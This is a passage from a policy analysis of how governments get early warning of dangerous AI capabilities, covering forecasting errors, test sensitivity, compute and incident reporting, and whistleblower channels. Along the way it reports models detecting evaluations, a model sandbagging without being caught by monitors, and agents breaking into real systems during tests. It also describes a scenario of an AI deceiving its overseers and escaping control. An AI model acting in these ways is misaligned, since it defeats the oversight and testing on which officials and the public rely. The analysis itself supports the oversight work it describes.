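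The token budget used in testing can change a forecast greatly. The best models in the study had an 80% horizon of about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. If the threshold is eight hours and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an official using the smaller budget would expect about nine months of notice, while one using the larger budget would find that the models had already crossed the threshold.

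The larger budget also raised the estimated rate of progress, by about 60% for models from the previous year. If the same ratio applied to the February estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to about 2.9. Lyptus saw a similar effect on a single model, GPT-5.3 Codex, whose horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its budget went from two million tokens to ten million.

UK AISI kept the small budget in its May estimates because, without the limit, models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. It now tests frontier models at several budgets. The larger budgets are more relevant to a warning because a serious attacker is unlikely to stop at 2.5 million tokens, which would cost about $6 at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices on Zero Energy.

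The choice of success rate mainly affects the forecast date. In November 2025 the institute found the same eight-month doubling time for the 50% and 80% horizons. But if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, it reaches any threshold two doublings later, or about nine months at 4.7 months per doubling. The 50% horizon is usually the better choice for early warning, since an attacker who can retry doesn't need a model that succeeds 80% of the time.

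### How the forecasts compared with what happened

By November 2025, AI progress had outpaced METR's original trend. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. With a doubling time of seven months, the best model nine months later should have reached about two hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an estimated horizon of 4.9 hours, and even the bottom of its interval, 2.7 hours, is above the forecast. METR had changed its tasks in between, but the forecast is still only 2.4 hours if it starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon on the newer tasks.

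When METR tested the early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026, the seven-month trend implied a result of about three hours, but the actual result was at least 16 hours. METR had noted in 2025 that progress might have sped up to a doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. That faster range would have correctly predicted the result for Opus 4.5, but only a doubling time close to three months would have been fast enough to predict the one for Mythos Preview.

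The cyber estimates can mislead even more if someone uses them to predict a particular attack. The Last Ones, an attack on a simulated network, would take a person about 20 hours. That is 75 times Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.7 months, a forecast starting from that model's release in September 2025 would put 80% success in early 2028. But by July 2026, the best models were already completing the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. Sonnet 4.5 was a little behind the frontier, and a simulated network differs from a set of narrow tasks, but much of the error probably comes from the token limit. Attempts on The Last Ones could use 100 million tokens, 40 times as many as the horizon estimate allowed. UK AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction.

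The institute's own experts also underestimated progress, even though they kept raising their forecasts. TRT Haber reports that they had planned to use Zero Energy for several months. Officials without the institute's test results and early access to models shouldn't assume they would have done better.

All these errors are in the same direction, but they come from one period in which progress accelerated, and a forecaster who shortens forecasts too much to correct for them would miss a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent pace partly to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but they can't once it is a large part. The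 cyber results of late 2026 show no sign of a slowdown, but the prediction also covers 2027, and METR would need longer tasks to detect a slowdown.

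## Why a warning can come late or not at all

A forecast of when models will become dangerous starts from test results. If the tests understate a model's ability, the warning comes late. If no test covers an ability, there may be no warning until someone uses that ability.

### A model of missed detections

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a simple mathematical model to show how much the quality of tests matters. They place all dangerous abilities on one scale of severity, *y*. The best AI system at time *t* has a true level, *y*t, which evaluators can't observe. They estimate it by running tests aimed at different levels and taking the highest level at which a test detects something. A test aimed above the true level detects nothing, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

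The main variable is test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), the rate at which tests detect an ability around level *y*. It is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none. The chance that the estimate is still at or below some level *y* is:

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*t

If sensitivity is the same at every level, this becomes exp(−*r*(*y*t − *y*)). Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the true level has risen two units past a danger threshold. The chance that nobody has noticed is then exp(−1), or about 37%. If *r* is 2, the chance is about 2%.

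Bova and colleagues define bias as the average estimate minus the true level. They describe it as positive, but their formula makes it negative, so it is easier to treat it as a shortfall. With constant sensitivity, the shortfall settles at about 1/*r*. The lag is the time between a system crossing the threshold and the first estimate above it.

The examples use a scale from 0 to 10, and the true level rises by one unit per period. The threshold is 5, except in the last row of the table. The results correspond to a sensitivity of 2 for the strong tests and 0.5 for the weak ones, falling to 0.1 where tests run out.

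| Tests | Average lag, if evaluators notice the crossing | Chance of never noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | 0.5 periods | Close to zero |
| Weak at every level | 1.5 periods | Just under 10% |
| Strong up to level 6, then very few | Just under 0.5 periods | About 10% |
| Weak up to level 6, then very few | 1.27 periods | 40% |
| Either kind, with the threshold set above the level where tests run out | About 1 period | Over 80% |

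The average lag can be misleading because it leaves out crossings that nobody noticed. When the weak tests run out at level 6, it falls from 1.5 periods to 1.27, even though the testing has become worse. Officials who judge a testing programme by how quickly it caught the dangers it found could be misled in the same way. The bottom rows are the most relevant today, since both METR and UK AISI have been running out of tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

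The model implies that concentrating spending on a single goal can backfire. If evaluators build tests only for the level they expect next, the shortfall grows, because they choose each new test using estimates that were already too low. If they test only around a distant threshold, they don't see the trend towards it and may find out too late that they set it too high. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Starting late leaves evaluators with less time to build the same tests and less idea of where to aim them.

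A record of accurate estimates can also hide a coming failure. In one simulation, developers fund plenty of tests early on, then cut back as competition grows. The early tests keep the estimates accurate until AI systems outgrow them, and then the estimates suddenly fall further short.

The model has no false alarms, and its single scale can't represent an AI system that is dangerous because it combines several moderate abilities. It also assumes that failing the harder tests gives no information about the easier ones. But one mistake, such as setting too small a computing budget, can make an AI system fail many tests at once, so the chance of missing a danger may be higher than the formula gives. Bova and colleagues also looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and found it hard to infer their sensitivity. The model is therefore useful for comparing testing strategies, but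 its percentages aren't estimates of how often UK AISI or CAISI would miss a danger.

### Turning a low score into months

To express a shortfall in months, suppose evaluators measure ability as a time horizon that doubles every *D* months. If their tests find only 1/*k* of the true horizon, the measured horizon reaches the threshold when the true one is already *k* times as high. Getting there takes log2(*k*) extra doublings:

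delay = *D* × log2(*k*)

If *D* is 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimates, the warning comes 4.7 months late when tests find half the true horizon (*k* = 2) and 9.4 months late when they find a quarter.

When errors have separate causes, their factors multiply and their delays add up. If poor prompts lower the measured horizon by a factor of 1.5 and a small budget lowers it by a further factor of 2, the measurement is too low by a factor of 3 and the warning comes about 7.4 months late. The real delay can be longer because developers release models at intervals, so evaluators may have to wait for the next model before a score passes the threshold.

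### Too little effort, time or computing power

A small token budget can by itself cause a long delay. In UK AISI's study of budgets, the best models' horizon was about seven times as long with the larger budget. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, testing with the smaller budget would delay a warning by about 13 months. Even a generous budget may not show the limit of a model's ability. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model's results kept improving as it got more computing power.

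Evaluators often know that their results understate what a model can do. Bova and colleagues describe how METR tested one of OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 with far fewer resources than METR's own example protocol recommended. METR expected its results to be underestimates, partly because it had little time to improve the software around the model.

Short deadlines also force evaluators to choose which models to examine closely. The AI Security Institute planned to make this choice using quick automated tests, although it considered their accuracy low. If quick tests catch 80% of real jumps in ability, and slower tests confirm 80% of those, the two stages together catch only 64%. The institute also aims to put more effort into elicitation where it already believes the risk is higher. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but models that raised little concern beforehand get the least thorough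 tests.

### Tools that arrive after the test

A test before release covers the model with the tools available at the time. Developers may later add web search, a longer memory or a way for customers to fine-tune the model. Outsiders may write better software for running it or find new ways around its safeguards. The AI Security Institute lists such changes as reasons to test a model again.

New products built on a model can follow its release quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Officials can't assume that a test of the model alone also covers a product that keeps it working around the clock, although this doesn't mean that dots made the model more dangerous.

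Suppose a model launches with a horizon at half the dangerous level, and a forecast based on new releases gives officials 4.7 months of notice. If someone publishes software a month after launch that doubles the model's horizon, the model reaches the dangerous level 3.7 months earlier than forecast, with no new release to prompt a test. Retesting old models on a schedule would catch this, but it would take staff away from testing new ones.

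### Abilities that nobody tested for

In Bova and colleagues' model, a danger that no test covers has a 100% chance of being missed, because sensitivity there is zero. The delay formula doesn't help in this case because it corrects low scores, and an untested danger has no score to correct.

UK AISI chose its first areas of work partly by where the potential harm was greatest. It covered misuse in chemistry, biology and hacking; the effects of AI on people and society; models that act on their own; and safeguards. Within a year it had added criminal misuse and social destabilisation. Such a list can only include dangers that somebody has already thought of. For example, the institute simulated unsanctioned supply-chain attacks after agents had already attacked real systems.

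*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that late or missing warnings are hard to avoid with current knowledge. Nobody knows before training what abilities a model will have, and standard tests often miss important ones. Governments may therefore learn of a threshold only after a model has crossed it.

Open-ended testing may turn up something that nobody had written a test for. In what the AI Security Institute calls goal-based probing, an expert starts with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far the model can get. But experts usually try each scenario only once, so if an ability appears in one attempt out of ten, they would miss it 90% of the time.

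### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by asking 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score is how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family.

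Li and colleagues, who include researchers at UK AISI, treat these scores as an upper bound because they asked the models directly, and a model that isn't asked may never consider the question. The scores also depend on the method. Over 11% of the variation in how test-like the real conversations seemed came from which AI model had taken part in them.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers made models more or less aware of being tested. In some, this changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, the effect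 on open-weight reasoning models was small at most. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8 but considered the trend worth watching.

Most models rarely mention tests in their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very low rates, but adds that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without writing it down. Anthropic reports such unspoken awareness in Mythos 5. Evaluators therefore can't rule out test awareness by reading the reasoning alone.

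Test awareness can also leave officials without a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

The main concern for a capability test is that a model may do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do this without the company's monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to avoid detection, so the finding is not evidence that the model tends to do this without being told to.

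The risk that a model recognises a test and holds back matters most when the test finds nothing. A model that takes over a simulated network without cheating has the ability to do so, whether or not it recognised the test, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have held back. Officials should therefore be more sceptical of reassuring results than of alarming ones, and should ask how easily the model could tell that it was being tested. UK AISI has begun to measure this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models, one of them unreleased, could distinguish tests from real use.

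### A lead-time budget

Whether a delay matters depends on how much time there was to begin with. A simple budget counts from the release of the closed model that first has the ability:

spare time = months until open-weight models catch up − detection delay − decision time − time defenders need

If the result is negative, attackers can download a model with the ability before defenders have finished preparing. The table uses UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The one month for a decision and three months for defence are illustrative assumptions.

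| Case | Open-weight models catch up | Detection delay | Decision | Defence | Spare time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tests at release, slow catch-up | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 months |
| Accurate tests at release, fast catch-up | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Tests find half the ability, slow catch-up | 7 | 4.7 | 1 | 3 | −1.7 months |
| Tests find half the ability, fast catch-up | 4 | 4.7 | 1 | 3 | −4.7 months |
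| Accurate tests two months before release, fast catch-up | 4 | −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 months |

Even with slow catch-up, a modest error uses up the three spare months. They run out when *k* reaches 2^(3/4.7), or about 1.56, at which point the tests find about 64% of the true horizon. With fast catch-up, there is no room for error unless testers get the model before release.

In November 2026, Britain did well on the parts of the process that its officials control. The public warning about GPT-6.2 Astra came about two weeks after the model's release, leaving roughly three and a half to six and a half months before a comparable open-weight model is expected. That is plenty of time to patch software, but even a perfect test at release would have come too late for an organisation that needs a year to replace old systems.

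Decision time also depends on what officials have to decide. Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders on 15 April 2026, the same month that UK AISI published its first results for Claude Mythos Preview. Officials can send a letter quickly because it costs little. Deciding to pay for new equipment in hundreds of hospitals would take much longer, and each month of debate would leave the hospitals one month less to install it.

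The budget is optimistic in assuming that attackers wait for open-weight models, because they may instead steal a closed model or get around its safeguards. According to The Straits Times, Burnham said on 30 November that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. That doesn't show which models the attackers used, but it is a reason not to think that the danger starts only when open-weight models are released. A late warning can still help organisations that haven't been attacked yet.

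### False alarms

Governments can gain time by warning on weaker evidence, but more of their warnings will then be wrong. After a needless warning, network operators drop other work, patch in a hurry and sometimes break systems that were working. A developer may delay a useful product, and the response takes money away from real threats.

A false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next warning. If one in ten of the remaining recipients stops responding after each false alarm, only 59% still respond after five. Officials may also lose confidence in the testers, which Bova and colleagues list among the barriers to good testing. Under a tight deadline, people can dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then design new tests to justify doing so.

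A warning is worth giving when the probability of danger is above *c*/(*b* + *c*), where *b* is the harm a timely warning would prevent if the danger is real, and *c* is the harm the warning would do if it isn't, including lost trust. If *b* is nine times *c*, officials should warn at any probability above 10%. But about nine in ten warnings given near that threshold will be needless, and recipients who expect every warning to be right will conclude that the testers are incompetent.

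Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. At a low threshold, the tests flag 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, which gives nine correct warnings, nine false alarms and one missed danger. At a higher threshold, they flag 70% of the dangerous models and 2% of the safe ones, which gives seven correct warnings, about two false alarms and three missed dangers. Which threshold is better depends on *b* and *c*, and is as much for ministers to judge as for testers.

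More testing can also increase false alarms if officials react to the most worrying result. If 20 independent tests each have a 2% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. This is a serious limitation of Bova and colleagues' model, which bases its estimate on the highest positive result and assumes every positive is correct.

Barnett argues for acting early anyway, because acting too late may be impossible to reverse, for example if a dangerous model's weights become public. His argument is persuasive for the measures he proposes for now, such as tracking AI chips and requiring developers to report capabilities, which he expects to cost relatively little even if the danger never comes. It is weaker for measures like halting a release, where *c* is much larger.

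Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, which for now favours a fairly low threshold for issuing a warning. But false alarms are hard to count, because a warning that leads defenders to fix their systems in time can look needless afterwards.

Testers can reduce both kinds of error by gathering more evidence. Bova and colleagues suggest writing down, before a new test, which results would fit the current estimate and which would show that it is too low. Evaluators can also repeat a test that gives a surprising result before warning the public. If that takes two weeks, it shortens the lead time by two weeks. The delay is reasonable when there are three months to spare, but when there are none, it may be better to warn at once and say that the result is unconfirmed.

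## Signals from outside the test suite

Capability tests can miss an ability, and they usually start only when a model is close to release. Officials can get other information earlier, or from people the developer doesn't control. They can track how much computing power companies use, what companies report about risk, how much of the companies' research is already done by AI, what has gone wrong, and what worries staff and outside experts. Most of these signals are weaker than a good test, but officials can use them to decide which models to test and when to start.

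### Training compute

Officials can learn of a model's training compute, the number of calculations used to train it, before the model exists. Developers have to plan a large training run and reserve computers for it, so they can know in advance that a model will pass a compute threshold, according to a recital of the EU's AI Act (in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

Under the Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. If a provider spread a run of 10^26 operations evenly over 100 days, the model would pass the threshold on day 10, and the provider would have to give notice by day 24 at the latest.

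According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported to it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model can also qualify as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, so the rules can cover a very capable model that took little computing power to train.

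The United States briefly had a similar rule. It applied above 10^26 operations and ended when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

Compute predicts ability less well than it once did, partly because training methods keep improving. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 after about two years at the low estimate, and after less than seven months at the high one. Officials would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, but the estimates vary too widely for them to know how fast.

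A count of training operations also doesn't measure what a finished model gains from working longer on each task, such as the sevenfold rise in time horizon that UK AISI found in its study of token budgets.

Distributed training, which splits one run across many small computing clusters, could hide a big run from officials who watch large data centres. It matters less under a law that makes the developer report the run's total computation, provided the developer obeys.

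A compute report also doesn't show whether a model is good at hacking, biology or neither. Once every frontier model is above the threshold, a notification shows little more than that another one is coming. That still helps a testing institute with limited staff, because it can book its experts and computers months ahead.

### Developers' own risk reports

California's SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers it covers, but the reports it requires are about risk. The full set of duties applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The operation count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

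These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons, such as biological weapons, a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The company can publish these on the day of release, so they may give no advance warning.

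The summaries of risk from internal use that companies send to California's Office of Emergency Services could alert officials to a dangerous model long before customers get it. Companies send them every three months by default, but can set another "reasonable schedule". On the default schedule, an assessment finished just after one report may not reach officials for almost three months. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow by about 56% in three months.

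The summaries are also confidential and exempt from state public records requests. The law expressly allows California to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries on internal use. Unless the state finds another legal way to share them, the most useful information in the system could stay with an emergency office that has no model testers of its own.

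*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that transparency alone isn't enough. For early warning, the larger weakness is that the company both designs the assessment and summarises it. But SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and it holds companies to their own published frameworks. So a company has more reason to be careful in these reports than in a press release. New York's RAISE Act will add duties in a second state from 1 January 2027.

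### How much research AI already does

When a developer's models speed up its research, the next models may arrive sooner than past trends suggest. If research went twice as fast and nothing else held it back, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 2.4. With a reliable measure of this effect, officials could see when their other forecasts underestimate the pace of progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish information about how much of their research and engineering AI does. Such figures can measure different things, including the share of code that AI writes, the share of projects it leads, and the overall speed of research. Officials mainly need to know the overall speed of research, which is the hardest to measure.

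Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work on a new model and does it ten times as fast, while people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. The project then takes 28% of the original time (0.2 + 0.8/10), so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. A company could truthfully announce that AI does 80% of its work whether research had sped up fivefold or not at all.

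Companies also have an interest in what speed-up they report, because a high figure may impress investors and a low one may help them avoid stricter safety measures. Even people with no reason to mislead can misjudge it. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, so the trial is weak evidence about today's speed-up, but it is a good reason not to rely on staff surveys.

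An outside evaluator could draw a random sample of finished projects and work out from the records what people did and what AI did. The evaluator would also have to use the same definitions each quarter, since a company that changes what counts as "leading" a project can make the trend look faster or slower.

In November 2026, the EU's AI Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

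### Incident reports

An incident report describes something a model has already done, so it can't give advance warning of the ability itself. It can still come before serious harm, and it may reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

Several such warnings came in the summer of 2026. During a test, around 700 of OpenAI's agents helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic then disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had breached real organisations because a configuration error had left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. In The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*, Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, calls such events "early warning shots" from systems that aren't yet very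 powerful.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel of 40 experts, examined the Hugging Face case. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports that the case combined three conditions for losing control: a goal the developer did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. A capability test alone would have covered only the second condition. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

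News of an incident can take a long time to reach a government. In June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed files on an Australian government website connected with Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August and told the government on 10 September. That was between 10 and 15 weeks after the event, and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out.

A strict deadline would have shortened only the second delay, because reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers the incident. To shorten the first, developers would have to monitor their agents more closely, especially during tests in which an agent might reach the internet.

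SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it defines these incidents narrowly, so the law is better suited to recording harm than to giving early warning. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that doesn't require actual harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that read files on a government website would probably not meet any of these conditions.

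The EU requires companies to report serious incidents, but this has not given officials a full picture either. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, had received reports from the companies but had also learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that on 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had since changed.

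It is also legally uncertain whether the AI Act covers a model that gets out of a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test and affects the EU market. On that reading, a company might not have to report an agent that almost got out, although a near miss could be as good a warning as an actual escape.

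The companies may contest this reading in court. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and is studying the answers.

Pressure is growing for a wider system of incident reporting. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (Report, 2026) describes an open letter from about 400 scientists who want an international body to keep a registry of significant incidents and eventually make it public. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, has backed mandatory reporting. A registry would help because each company sees only its own failures, so a pattern across several companies may go unnoticed.

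A registry would also need figures on how much people use AI agents. If incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate per task has fallen by a third. Without usage figures, officials might conclude from the rising count that agents are becoming less reliable. They could also make that mistake if the count rose because more incidents were being reported.

### People inside the companies

Employees may know about a dangerous ability before anyone has written a report about it. The EU's AI Office has an online tool through which people who work with providers of general-purpose models, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff, can report concerns. They can write in any EU language without giving their names, then answer follow-up questions through the same secure inbox. Anonymity matters because so few people may know about an unreleased model that their employer could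 easily guess who had talked. A separate tool for complaints from the general public requires a name and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model providers.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, and from January 2027 the state's attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of their reports each year. These protections help only employees who decide to come forward, and employees may hesitate because they have seen only part of the evidence or could lose valuable shares in the company.

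*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a US government agency regularly interview employees at frontier developers, as governments already do in nuclear security and aviation. Staff would then have a routine reason to talk to officials and would not have to start the conversation themselves.

The choice of whom to interview matters. If five of a company's 500 employees know about a dangerous result and officials interview 25 employees at random, the chance of reaching at least one of the five is about 23%. Officials would do better to choose people from the teams that test and secure the newest models, though a company that wanted to hide something could anticipate this.

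Wasil and colleagues also propose placing government auditors inside companies, modelled on the inspectors who work permanently at American nuclear plants. These auditors would have privileged access to security information. In principle, they could notice a jump in a model's ability during training and check what staff say against the company's records. But auditors who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share their view of what is normal.

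In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to accept embedded evaluators. The pledges resemble the 2024 proposal, but they are voluntary, and the companies could withdraw them. Their value for early warning depends mostly on whether the evaluators can report a worrying result directly to a government. If evaluators need the company's permission first, the company will still decide when officials find out. The same applies to the external auditors promised under the White House accord.

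### Expert alerts

The EU has given outside experts a formal way to warn regulators. The Commission appointed the 60 members of the AI Act's scientific panel, most of them academics, in June 2026. Under the Act's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

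An alert allows the Commission to investigate, including by evaluating the model, but doesn't oblige it to. The implementing regulation on EUR-Lex requires at least a simple majority for an alert because of the possible consequences for the provider. If all 60 members count, 31 have to agree. This protects companies from the worries of a few experts, but it also slows the panel down, because a member who has seen strong evidence must first persuade 30 others.

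Article 90 doesn't give the panel access to models, so its members depend on published research, their own work and whatever the AI Office shares. They are unlikely to learn of a dangerous ability before a company releases the model. They are more likely to notice when several public results, each unremarkable alone, together indicate a problem.

The panel has so far worked mainly as an adviser. It discussed loss of control and AI that improves itself at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account of the 23 November meeting mentions no qualified alert. The incidents were already public by then, so an alert would have added legal weight but little new information.

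### Getting a report to someone who can act

These signals arrive in different offices. A 2024 design called coordinated disclosure would collect reports of dangerous abilities in one place. It borrows from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the software's maker privately so the maker can fix it before the public and potential attackers find out.

In the AI version, the process has four steps:

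1. A finder, such as a developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, discovers that a model has an ability that could threaten public safety.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside government, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and sends the important ones to the agencies that defend against that kind of threat.
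4. Those agencies investigate and prepare, if possible before the ability becomes public.

The design includes two imagined cases. In one, a developer finds before release that its model is good at attacking computer systems, and government and industry use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. In the other, improvements to an open-source biology tool make it better at designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, but regular reports let governments follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures.

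The second case also shows how a model's dangerous ability differs from a software flaw. A software owner can usually fix a flaw, and the danger falls as users install the fix, but there is no equivalent fix for an ability, especially in an open-weight model. Defenders may instead have to protect thousands of separate targets, so they need more notice than a software company does.

The scheme also depends on finders knowing what to report. If the definition of a dangerous ability is vague, cautious companies may report everything to avoid liability, and the coordinator will struggle to find the serious cases. Others may report nothing because they aren't sure the law protects them. The design therefore recommends a shared vocabulary for describing abilities and ranking their urgency.

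Wasil and colleagues ask whether the US government would notice an AI emergency and know what to do. Their three scenarios are an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, they describe how it could plausibly happen, list the ways officials could detect it, and look for gaps in the response.

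In the first scenario, a company's AI already makes the company's research two to three times as fast, and early estimates for a new model suggest a tenfold speed-up. Tests show that the model is nearly able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company uses it anyway, because it fears that a less careful competitor will do so first. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to contact in government. Officials have heard of the danger but consider other threats more urgent.

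The tests in this scenario work fairly well. The emergency develops because the results stay inside the company, so more testing by the company alone would not have helped, though an interview programme or a hotline might have. The scenario relies on contested assumptions, for instance that AI could greatly accelerate its own development and that developers might be unable to control its goals. Wasil and colleagues claim only that these are plausible enough to prepare for. Their recommendations are easier to accept than the scenario, since a hotline and a clear division of responsibilities would also be useful in a less dramatic emergency.

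Parts of both 2024 proposals now exist, though often in a weaker form or in only one place.

| Proposed in 2024 | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government evaluation of models | UK AISI and CAISI test some models before release, with the developers' consent |
| Duty to report dangerous abilities | No general US federal duty; California requires risk summaries, and the EU requires notice based mainly on compute |
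| One coordinator for all reports | Reports go to separate bodies; the US vulnerability clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, which is a narrower task |
| Channel for worried employees | Anonymous inbox in the EU; legal protection in California |
| Government auditors inside companies | Voluntary pledges to accept evaluators, and auditors whom the companies hire |

Britain came closest to the full process in November 2026. UK AISI was the finder, and the National Cyber Security Centre turned the result into advice for defenders. This worked partly because cyber defence already had an agency, a body of standard advice and an audience used to receiving it. According to the 2024 design for coordinated disclosure, no agency was clearly responsible for newer dangers, such as AI systems that deceive people or act on their own. A coordinator who receives a finder's report of one of these dangers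 may have nobody to pass it to.

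## Staff, money, facilities and independence

To judge a report that a model has a dangerous ability, a government needs staff who could have found that ability themselves. Those staff need computers to run models, secure rooms to discuss secret intelligence, and regular contact with the agencies that track hackers and weapons programmes. Britain has paid for much more of this than the United States has, at least in their civilian testing bodies.

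### What in-house testing requires

Skilled staff are the hardest to get. The British science department had one AI researcher in June 2023, when AISI's first chair arrived. Within a year AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now has more than 100. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. A government can therefore pay somewhat below market rates if the work is interesting enough, though probably not far below.

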